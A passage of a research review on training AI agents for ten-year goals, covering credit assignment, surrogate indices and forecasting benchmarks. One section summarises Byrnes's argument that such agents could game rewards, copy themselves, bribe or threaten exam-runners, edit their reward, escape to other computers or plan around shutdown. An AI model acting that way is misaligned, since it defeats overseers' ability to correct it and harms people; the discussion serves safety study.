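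A fuller record that included the test results and how the team had chosen each project might help the learner notice that the new projects differed from the old ones. The learner still couldn't know how much the difference mattered until some projects of the new kind had reached later stages. The late-stage figures can also be out of date, because projects now in the last stage began seven and a half years ago.

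### How far back the credit reaches

Even a discount factor of 0.99 can erase a distant reward almost completely. If an agent takes one step a day for ten years, a reward at the end counts for 0.99 to the power 3,650, or about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, of its full size. A trillion pounds in ten years' time would be worth about a hundredth of a penny today, so the agent would have practically no incentive to pursue it.

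A daily discount factor of 0.9999 would keep 69 per cent of a reward's value over ten years, but each estimate would then depend on thousands of days of later events, most of them unrelated to the decision, which makes it noisier. Another solution is to count in larger steps. Over four stages, a factor of 0.99 per stage preserves 96 per cent of the value. Methods that group many small actions into one larger step are called temporal abstraction, and Silver and Sutton expect new ones to let agents reason over ever longer periods.

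The simplest form of temporal-difference learning also passes information back slowly. When a project fails in the last stage, only the last-stage estimate changes immediately. The third-stage estimate changes the next time a project moves from the third stage to the last, and so on back to the start. Replaying old records speeds this up, and it takes computing rather than calendar time.

Eligibility traces are another remedy. Each state the project passes through has a trace, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by γλ at every later step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. When an error occurs, the learner updates the estimate for every earlier state in proportion to its trace. With γ at 1 and λ at 0.8, a failure in the last stage leads to a full correction of that stage's estimate, 80 per cent of that correction for the third stage, 64 per cent for the second and 51 per cent for the first.

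The choice of λ matters most when the record is incomplete. When λ is 0, the learner relies entirely on the value of the next state and would overvalue projects that only looked good in early tests. When λ is 1, it credits each state according to the final outcome, which protects against this mistake, but a complete correction takes the full ten years. The estimates are also noisier because they include the effects of luck along the way. Intermediate settings trade these problems against each other.

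### Bonuses that leave the goal unchanged

A developer who doesn't want to wait for a learned value function can add rewards for progress by hand, but these are risky if they are poorly chosen. An agent that earns a bonus whenever a project enters the second stage could move the same project back and forth forever to collect the bonus each time.

Potential-based reward shaping prevents this. The developer gives each state a potential, Φ(s), a rough guess at how promising it is, and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. Without discounting, a project that moves from a potential of 2 to a potential of 5 gets a bonus of 3, and moving back gives it a bonus of −3. The bonuses along any route add up to the final potential minus the starting one. If every ending has the same potential, every complete route gets the same total bonus, so the bonuses don't change which policy is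 best.

A good guess can therefore speed up learning a great deal, and a bad one slows it down without changing the goal. But the learner still needs the final reward to tell which route is better, because every complete route earns the same total bonus.

### Working back from a known result

Other methods wait until an episode ends and then divide up the result. RUDDER, the best known of these, trains a neural network to predict an episode's final reward as it processes the steps in order. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) explains that RUDDER then splits the predicted reward into contributions from each step. If the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when a team changes its supplier, that decision receives a credit of 0.5, even if the project ends years later.

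One later method gives each step its own reward and adjusts these rewards until their sum is as close as possible to the total reward. Another divides the total equally among the steps. This is crude, but over many episodes, a step that often appears in successful ones still receives more reward than one that doesn't.

*RUDDER* (2018) shows how much better credit assignment can help. It varied the number of steps between an action and its reward in an artificial task. Monte Carlo learning, which credits each step with the total reward that follows it, needed about 11,000 episodes on average with a delay of 10 steps and about 73,000 with a delay of 50. The RUDDER method needed roughly 3,000 to 4,200 across the delays tested, with no clear upward trend. Q-learning, a standard form of temporal-difference learning, needed about 467,000 at a delay of 40 steps.

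This is strong evidence that a long horizon need not make learning much slower. But RUDDER still needed thousands of completed episodes, and few organisations will finish thousands of ten-year projects.

Hindsight credit assignment compares how likely an action is given the result with how likely it is overall. Suppose teams hire an outside adviser in 20 per cent of all projects but in 40 per cent of those that succeed. The ratio is 2, so by Bayes' theorem success is twice as likely with an adviser as it is on average. A ratio of 1 means the action has no connection with success and deserves no credit.

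Hindsight credit can use a result more efficiently, but it can't replace a comparison that nobody made. An action can be connected to an outcome without causing it. In Zhang's example of the doctor and the hidden trait, every patient recovers, so knowing that a patient recovered doesn't change the probability that the patient got the drug. The ratio of the probabilities with and without that knowledge is 1, whether giving everyone the drug would save lives or cause deaths.

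### Tests on language-model agents

Researchers have adapted all these ideas to language models this year. They usually compare their methods with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1. GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit.

In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer hard questions by searching through documents. After each search or page visit, their method measures the probability that a fixed copy of the original model assigns to the correct answer. From this it derives d, roughly the distance still to go, and the credit for a step is the logarithm of the ratio of d before the step to d after it. Halving the distance therefore earns 0.69 whether the agent is near the answer or far from it, while moving from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. These credits add up like shaping bonuses, so an agent gains nothing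 in total by adding useless searches.

The full method also shares credit with the two steps before a useful discovery, because a search may produce only a link that the agent opens later. Across four search benchmarks, it raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model to 34.0 per cent, compared with 29.5 for GRPO, and that of a 30-billion-parameter model to 38.1, compared with 32.5. These gains are useful, but smaller than those from simple outcome-based training with GRPO. GRPO raised the smaller model's score by 16 points, from 13.4 before training, and better credit assignment added another 4.5.

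TRACE can assign credit only if the correct answer is already known. That answer is easy to supply when the developers write the questions, but not when a team is choosing a drug target. Tao and colleagues also note that the method may not suit tasks with long or open-ended answers, such as a code change across several files.

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested how well an ordinary value function judges individual actions. They stopped agents partway through a task, tried several next actions, and played each one out several times to see which worked best. They then checked whether the value function ranked the actions in the same order. Its rankings were less accurate for decisions further from the end of the task, and for the most distant third they were close to random guessing.

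This result casts some doubt on relying on value functions for ten-year goals, because the tasks were short. They came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After training with the researchers' own method, agents took about 19 steps per episode in ALFWorld and 7 in WebShop.

Liu and colleagues address this by training the value function to predict the probability of success directly, as well as the total reward. An action gets credit if it raises this probability, and the training algorithm gives the credit less weight when the predictions have been unreliable. Across three simulated environments, success rates were 1.5 to 4.1 percentage points higher than with the strongest rival method. The largest difference was on WebShop, where the success rate was 83.8 per cent, compared with 79.7 per cent for the rival. On AppWorld, a test of using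 everyday apps, one of the two models did slightly worse on average than the best rival.

Checking a value function's reliability means comparing its past predictions with actual results. This takes minutes in a simulation, but in a field where results take ten years, a developer would have to wait that long before knowing how far to trust the value function.

In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) show the model the final outcome after an episode ends and measure how much more or less probable each of its actions then looks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method succeeded on 96.35 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 79.43 per cent of WebShop tasks, about 5.5 points better on each than GiGPO, which compares actions that agents took from the same situation in different attempts. Chakrabarti and Indurthi stress that their weights measure how relevant an action was to the outcome,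 not whether the action caused it.

GACA, the method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for the individual step. It gives the step's credit more weight when the model's response was surprising. It matters which steps get more weight, because shuffling the weights at random among the steps of each attempt cut the success rate on ALFWorld from 96.88 to 88.54 per cent.

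| Method | Test | Rival method | Success rate of rival | Success rate of method | Length of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Average of four search benchmarks, 30-billion-parameter model | GRPO | 32.5% | 38.1% | Up to 60 tool calls and 4 minutes in training |
| Success-aware value function | WebShop, 7-billion-parameter model | BEACON | 79.7% | 83.8% | About 7 steps on average |
| RELACE | ALFWorld, 1.5-billion-parameter model | GiGPO | 90.9% | 96.4% | Up to 50 steps |
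| GACA | ALFWorld, 1.5-billion-parameter model | HGPO | 94.9% | 96.9% | Up to 50 steps |

The margins for RELACE and GACA are less certain than they look, because the researchers took the scores for competing methods from other papers. The GACA figure also comes from the best of many checkpoints, although the final one scored almost as well, at 96.1 per cent. A more general risk, which *The Horizon Gap* lists as an open problem, is that the step-by-step signals used to train agents and those used to test them are based on the same mistaken idea of progress.

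All the episodes are short in real time as well as in steps. A round of GACA training on ALFWorld took about 372 seconds and covered 128 attempts, so the full run of 300 rounds took about 31 hours and used 38,400 attempts. If each attempt had taken ten years, 300 rounds would have taken 3,000 years, even with all the attempts in a round running at once.

### Why the final result must still arrive

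These methods divide credit with less noise, which can greatly reduce the number of results a learner needs. The learner must still observe the final result at least once.

Temporal-difference learning can pass a final value back through the earlier stages of a project, but it can't supply that value. Suppose the organisation in the four-stage example is only seven and a half years old, so no project has finished the last stage. It can still measure how many projects get through each of the first three stages, and these rates imply that 12% reach the last one (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12). A project entering the last stage is then worth about eight times as much as a new one. But if every project fails in the last stage, both are worth nothing.

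A learner can learn only a little from one success or failure. After a single success, they might believe that the last stage always works, and they would need dozens of results to tell a 50 per cent chance from a 30 per cent chance with any confidence. No method of credit assignment changes this, because a pass-or-fail result still carries at most one bit of information.

How much this limits a field depends on how closely new decisions resemble old ones. A value function fitted to decades of finished drug projects could already give Insilico some credit for choosing TNIK, now that its drug has reached phase III. But the older drugs came mostly from targets that people chose by other methods. If targets chosen by software tend to fail for different reasons, developers can learn this only from the results of such targets.

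Better credit assignment is therefore most useful where organisations repeat similar work in recorded stages and already have many finished cases. It helps least with the first attempt at something new. Even Silver and Sutton accept that experience in the physical world takes time. Their example is a new drug, which needs real trials however good the AI that designed it. They suggest that such delays may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

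### What such agents would pursue

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents could become extremely capable. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he objects that nobody knows how to give them goals that match what their users want.

An agent may find an unwelcome way to earn its reward. If the reward for improving someone's fitness depends on the steps their tracker records, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Byrnes's example of a long-term goal is learning Spanish over five years, with exam results as the reward. A very capable agent might copy itself, gather money by any means in case it proved useful, and bribe or threaten whoever ran the exam.

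The other problem comes from the value function. An agent chooses plans by their estimated value, and the actual reward corrects the estimate only afterwards. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they expect to regret it, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. An agent's estimates could likewise lead it to resist what its designers intended to reward. For some plans, such as escaping to another computer or editing its own reward, the correction would come too late. Long delays make this worse, since in the Spanish example the exam provides no correction for five years.

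Silver and Sutton's partial answer is that users would give feedback along the way, and a learning system would use it to adjust which measurements count as rewards. In their example, if an agent told to make paperclips began to cause distress, the system would change the agent's goal long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They add that this would not guarantee perfect alignment. Byrnes replies that the agent could pressure people into giving good feedback, and that choosing flexibly among possible rewards doesn't help if all of them lead to dangerous behaviour.

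Byrnes also quotes a talk in which Sutton asked whether the threat is really a property of AI systems, which "don't even exist yet", or something people project onto them. Byrnes answers that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* itself predicts what future agents will do by reasoning about their algorithms, so critics can do the same.

Byrnes argues from reasoning rather than experiments, and his most alarming examples assume agents far more capable than those that complete simulated shopping tasks in seven steps. He expects that developers can correct bad behaviour for some time yet by switching an agent off, changing its reward and trying again, but he thinks this will fail once an agent can anticipate the correction and plan around it.

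A reward that covered only the next hour would give an agent less reason to gather money or power. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a related approach called MONA, which is meant to stop agents from carrying out long-term plans that people don't understand. Byrnes thinks this kind of approach is too limiting, because an agent that cares only about the next hour can't make good plans for the next ten years.

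## The case for statistically validated short-term proxies

Someone must have observed some final results, however well a learner assigns credit. Supporters of validated proxies point out that these results can come from past cases. If old records link an early measure to the final outcome, a developer can use that measure to predict the outcomes of new cases. The developer can first test the method on old cases whose outcomes are known.

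### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for using a proxy in place of the final outcome in a trial. Among people with the same proxy value, the distribution of final outcomes must be the same whichever treatment they received. In symbols, P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S), where Y is the final outcome, S is the proxy and T is the treatment.

Suppose doctors give patients a drug that lowers blood pressure to prevent strokes. Under Prentice's condition, patients with the same blood pressure at the end of the trial have the same risk of a later stroke, whether they took the drug or a placebo. If the drug also makes blood clot more easily, the condition fails, because patients on the drug will have more strokes than placebo patients with the same blood pressure.

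A single measure rarely captures all of a treatment's effects. An education programme might raise wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills, but a mathematics test would measure only the first. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines several early measures into one prediction of the final outcome.

### How the surrogate index works

The method uses two data sets. A new experiment records who received the treatment and each participant's early measures, but its final outcomes are still years away. An older data set contains the same early measures and the final outcomes, and it doesn't need to record any treatment.

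The surrogate index is the average final outcome in the old data for people with early measures s and background x:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], in the old data

If the experiment assigned the treatment by a simple lottery, the estimated long-run effect is the difference between the average index in the two groups:

τ = E[μ(S, X) | treated] − E[μ(S, X) | untreated], in the new experiment

The difference between the groups' average indexes equals the true effect under three assumptions. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition applied to all the early measures and background facts together: once these are known, a person's expected outcome doesn't depend on the treatment. Comparability means that people with the same measures and background have the same outcomes, on average, in both data sets, so the old data give the right expectation. Under these two assumptions, each group's average index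 equals its eventual average outcome. Unconfounded treatment means that nothing outside the recorded background influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared. The lottery ensures this, so the treatment must have caused the difference between the groups.

Suppose a government wants to know how a training course affects earnings ten years later. In old records, people with neither a job nor a new qualification after one year earn £16,000 in year ten. Those with a job earn £6,000 more, and those with a qualification earn £4,000 more. In a new experiment, the course raises the share of people with a job after one year from 50 to 60 per cent, and the share with a qualification from 20 to 45 per cent. The average index, or predicted year-ten earnings, is £19,800 without the course and £21,400 with it, so the predicted effect is £1,600.

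Suppose the course also introduces people to employers who promote them years later, which raises earnings by an average of £500. Neither early measure captures this, so surrogacy fails and the true effect is £2,100. Or suppose instead that so many people now hold the qualification that it adds only £2,000 to earnings. Then comparability fails and the true effect is £1,100.

The government could not discover either mistake from its two data sets. Athey and colleagues prove that such data cannot contradict the three assumptions, because neither data set records both the treatment and the final outcome. Researchers can instead check an index by hiding the final results of a completed experiment, predicting them with the index and comparing the two. Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of indices that have passed such checks, for reuse in later studies of similar programmes.

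### The surrogate paradox

Surrogacy can fail even when a treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy, if something unrecorded influences both the proxy and the outcome. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*, give the example of a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. An index that relies on viewing attributes some of the effect of free time to viewing, and so overstates the benefit of getting people to watch more.

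The index can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose half of a service's users have plenty of free time. They watch 20 hours a month, and 90 per cent of them renew however much they watch. The other half are busy and watch 5 hours a month. Of these, 60 per cent renew, but that share falls by 5 percentage points for each hour less they watch. The service can't tell the two groups apart. In its records, 15 extra hours of viewing go with a renewal rate 30 points higher, or 2 points per hour.

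The service then tries a home page that promotes long series. Users with free time watch 4 hours more. Busy users struggle to find anything short and watch 1 hour less. Average viewing rises from 12.5 to 14 hours, so the index predicts that renewals will rise by 3 points. But renewals among busy users fall to 55 per cent, and the overall rate falls from 75 to 72.5 per cent. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a proxy that correlates with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

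A company that has already run many long experiments can correct for hidden causes with a method that Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) develop in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*. Random assignment gives the two groups in each experiment the same amount of free time on average, so if the experiments that increased viewing also increased renewals, free time can't be the reason. However, the correction works only if the hidden cause and the proxy affect the outcome separately, so that an extra hour of viewing raises the chance of renewal as much for busy users as for everyone else, which isn't true of the invented service above.

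### The proximal surrogate index

Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, propose a correction that needs two stand-ins for the hidden cause rather than a stock of earlier experiments. In job training, the hidden cause might be ability. One stand-in could be a test score from before the training that reflects ability but is otherwise unrelated to the training or to early earnings. The other could be a survey of motivation after the training, if the answers have no direct effect on later earnings.

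In the old data, the method looks for a formula that uses the early measures, the background facts and the test score. Among people with the same early measures and background, the formula's average must match the average final outcome at every level of the motivation survey. People with different survey answers tend to differ in ability even if their early earnings are the same, so the formula can match their average outcomes only if the test score, not early earnings, accounts for the effect of ability. In the new experiment, the lottery makes average test scores equal in both groups, so the test-score part of the formula cancels out when the groups are compared. The remaining difference is the effect of the training through the early measures.

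Hung and Chen tested this on a randomised trial of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the participants at random, hid the final outcome in one half and the treatment in the other, and used earnings and employment in years two and three to predict earnings in year four. As stand-ins, they used whether participants had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language.

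| Method | Estimated effect on weekly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's own result | $15.30 | $5.49 |
| Ordinary surrogate index | $7.05 | $3.70 |
| Ordinary index with the stand-ins as background facts | $7.30 | $3.69 |
| Proximal surrogate index | $16.43 | $7.92 |

The ordinary index captured less than half of the effect. Hung and Chen attribute this to trainees earning less for a while because they are in class instead of at work. In the old data, low early earnings are often a sign of low ability, so they lower the index even when they reflect an investment in training.

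The test is encouraging but weak. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the proximal estimate runs from about $1 to $32, which also includes the ordinary index's estimate. The random split guaranteed that the groups were comparable, which isn't possible in real applications. The method still assumes that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures, and that the stand-ins are informative enough about the hidden cause. The choice of stand-ins is also doubtful, because speaking English as a first language could raise later wages directly.

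### The link with value functions

A surrogate index serves much the same purpose as a value function, and surrogacy corresponds to the assumption that the recorded state is complete. In the four-stage example, the new way of choosing projects broke this assumption, because even among projects that had passed the first stage, knowing how the team chose them would have helped predict success.

*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) brings the two methods closer together. The ordinary index suits a treatment that ends early, such as a short course, but a new curriculum or a redesigned app stays in place and keeps having effects. Huang and colleagues use each period's measures to predict the next period's, repeating this as far ahead as needed. This assumes that the latest measures capture all the influence of earlier treatment, which is the same as assuming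 a complete state. In two experiments on the messaging service WeChat, each with more than a million users, the method reduced bias by an average of 59.8 per cent compared with two simpler ways of extrapolating.

### Six quarters of job data

Athey and colleagues tested their index on GAIN, a Californian programme of the late 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside county, a lottery assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed both for 36 quarters, or nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points.

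To see whether anyone could have known this sooner, Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's later results. They fitted an index to 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had been in the programme there. With only the first six quarters of Riverside data, the index gave an estimate close to the nine-year effect on employment. Its standard error was 35 per cent smaller than the direct estimate's, because a prediction leaves out the random ups and downs of later years.

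This is a fairly demanding test of comparability, because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other places put more emphasis on training. But the final outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, so it included the six already used in the index. Those six accounted for more than a sixth of the total effect, since the programme's benefits were large at first and then shrank.

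The contrast with Job Corps suggests that early earnings are a good proxy when a programme works by getting people into jobs quickly. Riverside's programme did this, and early employment records show it directly. Job Corps took people out of work to train them, and early earnings understated the benefit. Both were job-training programmes, so a library of indices would need to distinguish programmes by how they work, not just by subject.

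### Two weeks at Netflix

The largest of these tests comes from Netflix, which compares versions of its service by showing them to random groups of users. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 of these experiments on recommendation algorithms, with 1,098 test versions. They used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its average over 63 days. An index like this, which predicts a long-run measure from its own early values, is called an auto-surrogate.

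Zhang and colleagues report that the index and the 63-day results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. That figure can only be rough, because they also report that about 86.5 per cent of the index's results and 79 per cent of the 63-day results were not statistically significant. Those shares allow at most 92.5 per cent agreement. Agreement is also easy when most versions make no clear difference. Answering "no significant effect" every time would have matched the 63-day results in 79 per cent of cases.

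The figures for launches are more informative. If Netflix launched every version with a significant positive effect on the index, 79 per cent of those launches would also have passed at 63 days. They would have included 65 per cent of all the versions that passed at 63 days. Some of the misses may be errors in the 63-day results, which are noisy themselves. No version that passed on the index turned out to be significantly harmful.

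Shorter tests may still be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the good versions. Netflix would need to run about 53 per cent more tests to find as many good versions as before, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that shorter tests could allow it to run up to four times as many. At that upper limit, it would find about 2.6 times as many good versions as with the longer tests. A training algorithm could benefit in the same way, because using an early, imperfect reward allows more rounds of learning than waiting for an exact one.

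### Discounts at the *Boston Globe*

Estimating an effect is easier than using the estimate to make decisions. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) studied the harder task at the *Boston Globe*, which wanted to know which digital subscribers should get a discount. In August 2018 the newspaper ran a randomised experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, cutting the price for 806 of them from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks.

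Yang and colleagues built an index from revenue and reading habits in the first six months. They used it to choose a policy for who gets the discount, then judged the policy by actual revenue over 18 months. The policy earned significantly more than giving nobody a discount. Indices based on two to five months of data also led to better policies, but one month was too short, probably because the discount had not yet ended.

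Policies designed to increase raw early revenue showed no detectable gain over giving no discounts, probably because early revenue includes all of a discount's cost but only part of its benefit. A discount costs $15.52 per subscriber within eight weeks, while the benefit comes from people who would otherwise have cancelled months later. An index can allow for this because it gives weight to signs that a subscriber will stay.

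The index's policy earned $8 less per subscriber than a policy fitted to the actual 18-month results, but the difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from $24 less to $5 more. Choosing a policy also requires less accuracy than estimating an effect. Yang and colleagues show that a policy needs only the right sign of the effect for each type of subscriber. An index that put the benefit of a discount at $10 when it was really $50 would still lead to the right decision.

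### When early effects reverse

Short-run and long-run effects seem to have opposite signs only rarely on online platforms. Most of the 26 experts, from 15 platforms and four universities, at a workshop reported in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) thought so, and thought that simple auto-surrogates are often hard to beat. However, much of this is based on professional experience, and the group acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce.

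The known exceptions include pricing, changes to content quality, and games that charge players heavily at first and then lose them. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some rules that demoted clickbait and other low-quality posts. After one month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In another experiment, Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them. Their time on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than the control group's. In both cases, Facebook could have drawn the wrong conclusion from a 63-day test.

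Effects can also change in size over time. The music service Pandora found that changing the number of adverts could have more than twice the effect after a year as after two months. Estimates of the long-term effects based on ordinary records instead of experiments were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that an index's margin of error covers only statistical noise, not the possibility that its assumptions are wrong. An index can therefore look more precise than a long experiment but be less accurate.

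### From months to ten years

None of these tests predicted a distant outcome after only a small fraction of the wait. The table's last column shows how long a developer would have to wait to see the same share of a ten-year period.

| Test | Early data | Final outcome | Share of the period seen | Same share of ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN | First 6 quarters | Average employment over 36 quarters | 17% | 1.7 years |
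| Netflix | First 14 days | Average over 63 days | 22% | 2.2 years |
| *Boston Globe* | First 6 months | Revenue over 18 months | 33% | 3.3 years |
| Job Corps | Years 2 and 3 | Earnings in year 4 | 75% | 7.5 years |

A learner facing ten-year outcomes could have between nine and eighteen rounds of learning in thirty years, instead of three, if proxies required only the shares of the outcome period shown in the first three rows. This assumes that accuracy depends on the share of the period seen, whatever its length, and there is little reason to expect that. Netflix's users and rivals hardly change over 63 days, but laws, prices and technology all change over ten years, as they did for the invented training course whose qualification lost half its value. GAIN, one programme in one county, is the only success here on a comparable timescale.

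Few fields could check a ten-year index as thoroughly as Netflix checked its own. Fitting an index from experiments alone takes at least one long experiment for each measure in the index. Many large platforms have too few, even though they run more than 10,000 experiments a year. Other fields have far fewer long experiments. The economists Chen and Ritzwoller cite a review of early-childhood programmes that found only one randomised trial with results on long-term employment.

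Old experiments help most when the new treatments resemble the old ones. The workshop's participants generally agreed that an index works well only within one class of experiment, and that an index fitted to notification experiments could be very misleading about changes to ranking. Some decisions, such as Insilico's choice of TNIK, have no suitable class of past experiments to draw on.

### When the proxy becomes the target

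Even a proxy that predicts very well can fail once people choose actions to raise it. Selection alone can cause this. Suppose a company scores product designs whose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The score equals the true quality for 999 designs in every 1,000, but the remaining one scores 15 because of a flaw in the measure. Across all designs, the correlation between score and quality is 0.99, yet the designs with the highest scores have an average quality of only 5.

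If the company tries 10 designs and picks the one with the highest score, it can expect a quality of about 9. If it tries 10,000, it will almost certainly pick a flawed design, with a higher score but an expected quality of only 5. A check on a random sample of a few hundred designs would probably have found nothing wrong. This is over-optimisation, and it happens here without anyone intending to cheat.

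People can also invent new ways to raise a proxy. One workshop participant described a platform on which activity after 7 days had predicted activity after 60 days. A team could raise the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the resulting visits would not reflect the interest that had made the figure a good predictor. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. Clicks on informative adverts predict purchases, but a misleading advert can attract as many clicks and sell nothing. In both cases, the old data were collected before anyone tried to raise the proxy this way, so the decision to use the proxy causes comparability to fail. Similar worries apply to tumour measurements in cancer trials and to reward models, programs that learn to imitate people's ratings.

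Most of the successful tests involved little optimization of the proxy. Zhang and colleagues compared the two sets of results after the Netflix tests had finished. At the *Boston Globe*, the policy only determined who got one fixed discount, so it could not create an offer that raised the index without raising revenue. Outcome-based training optimizes much more strongly, because a model may try many thousands of different actions.

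An index that combines several measures is harder to game than a single measure. A misleading advert may win clicks, but visitors who feel tricked won't stay long, so an index that includes time on the site is more reliable. The *Boston Globe* also kept some randomness in who received offers, which let Yang and colleagues update the policy if subscribers' behaviour changed. Sigerson and colleagues recommend that platforms keep running at least a few long experiments, because only these can show whether an index still works, although the first such check would take ten years for an index that predicts ten-year outcomes.

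## The case for training on past cases and short-dated forecasts

A decision made in 2016 already has its ten-year result. Archives hold millions of past decisions with known results, and thousands of smaller questions are settled every day, such as who won an election or how hot it got in Dallas. Supporters of this position want models to practise on both, so that nobody has to wait years for results. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) write that "Time creates free supervision."

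### Hiding the future

A model can practise on a past case only if it doesn't know how the case ended. The developer picks a date, say 1 March, and a question that someone could have asked that day, such as whether a central bank would cut interest rates by 1 April. The model reads only text published by 1 March, reasons about it and gives a probability. The developer then looks up what the bank did, scores the forecast and uses the score to train the model.

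The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

B = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

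The Brier score gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, an honest forecast scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, where lower is better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than always saying 50 per cent.

### Three trained forecasters

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and then added 100,000 questions generated by a program. For each market question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model saw the questions in date order and only once each, because repeating them made it learn the answers.

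On 1,265 later questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.215. Seven runs of the trained model, combined into one forecast, scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Polymarket's prices were more accurate than either, at 0.151. In a simulation that placed a one-share bet on every question, the trained model's bets made $52 on stakes of $433, and o1's made $39. Nearly all the trained model's profit came from questions on which the market was close to evenly split, so its forecasts on those questions seem to have contained information that the price did not reflect.

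GRPO, the algorithm that trained R1, needed a change to work on forecasts. It normally divides rewards by their standard deviation. With that step, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, and many were exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Without it, 7.9 per cent of forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening and the model's attempts cluster around that figure. Their rewards then vary about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The algorithm divides by that variation, so cases where the event doesn't happen get only about a quarter of the weight they should have relative to cases where it does. By the paper's formula, this pushes the model towards a forecast of about 94 per cent.

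For *Future-as-Label*, a program wrote all 5,120 training questions from a news archive frozen at a chosen date. A separate model, which could read later articles, worked out the answers. Training improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting website Metaculus. A model seven times its size, without this training, scored 0.211. The smaller model also became better calibrated, as the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 22 to 10 percentage points.

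Both projects selected the model's news for it. In *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues let the model search for its own evidence. They trained it on 2,113 settled Polymarket questions, with forecast dates 7 to 90 days before the answer. Filters blocked betting sites and removed pages from after the forecast date, and another model checked the remaining pages for hints of the answer.

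On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent, though Afifi and colleagues present the result as beating the frontier. Opus 4.5 is also now several releases old. The market's prices scored 0.189. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues kept only those on which the market was between 10 and 90 per cent. Training did improve the model's calibration, and it raised the share of questions the model answered from 79 per cent to nearly all.

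In one of their published examples, from June 2026, a model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filters rejected both pages the model tried to open, and the newest article it could find dated from August 2024. In its notes, it listed what Trump might do "if elected" as uncertain. It gave a 20 per cent chance of a meeting, none took place, and the forecast scored an excellent 0.04. In training, that score would have rewarded a model for reasoning from evidence almost two years out of date, and only a large number of questions can average out such luck.

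Stronger models have similar trouble with hard questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested agents built on eight frontier models, and on about a quarter of its 287 questions the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50 per cent.

### FutureWorld's daily loop

A developer can avoid leakage altogether by asking questions that nobody can answer yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks such questions every day.

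The system generates questions using 72 websites and, at 20:00, selects 500 that should have answers by the next day. One example is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. The model makes four attempts at each question and has to search the web at least once before it gives a probability. The system stores every attempt in full, including the searches and their results.

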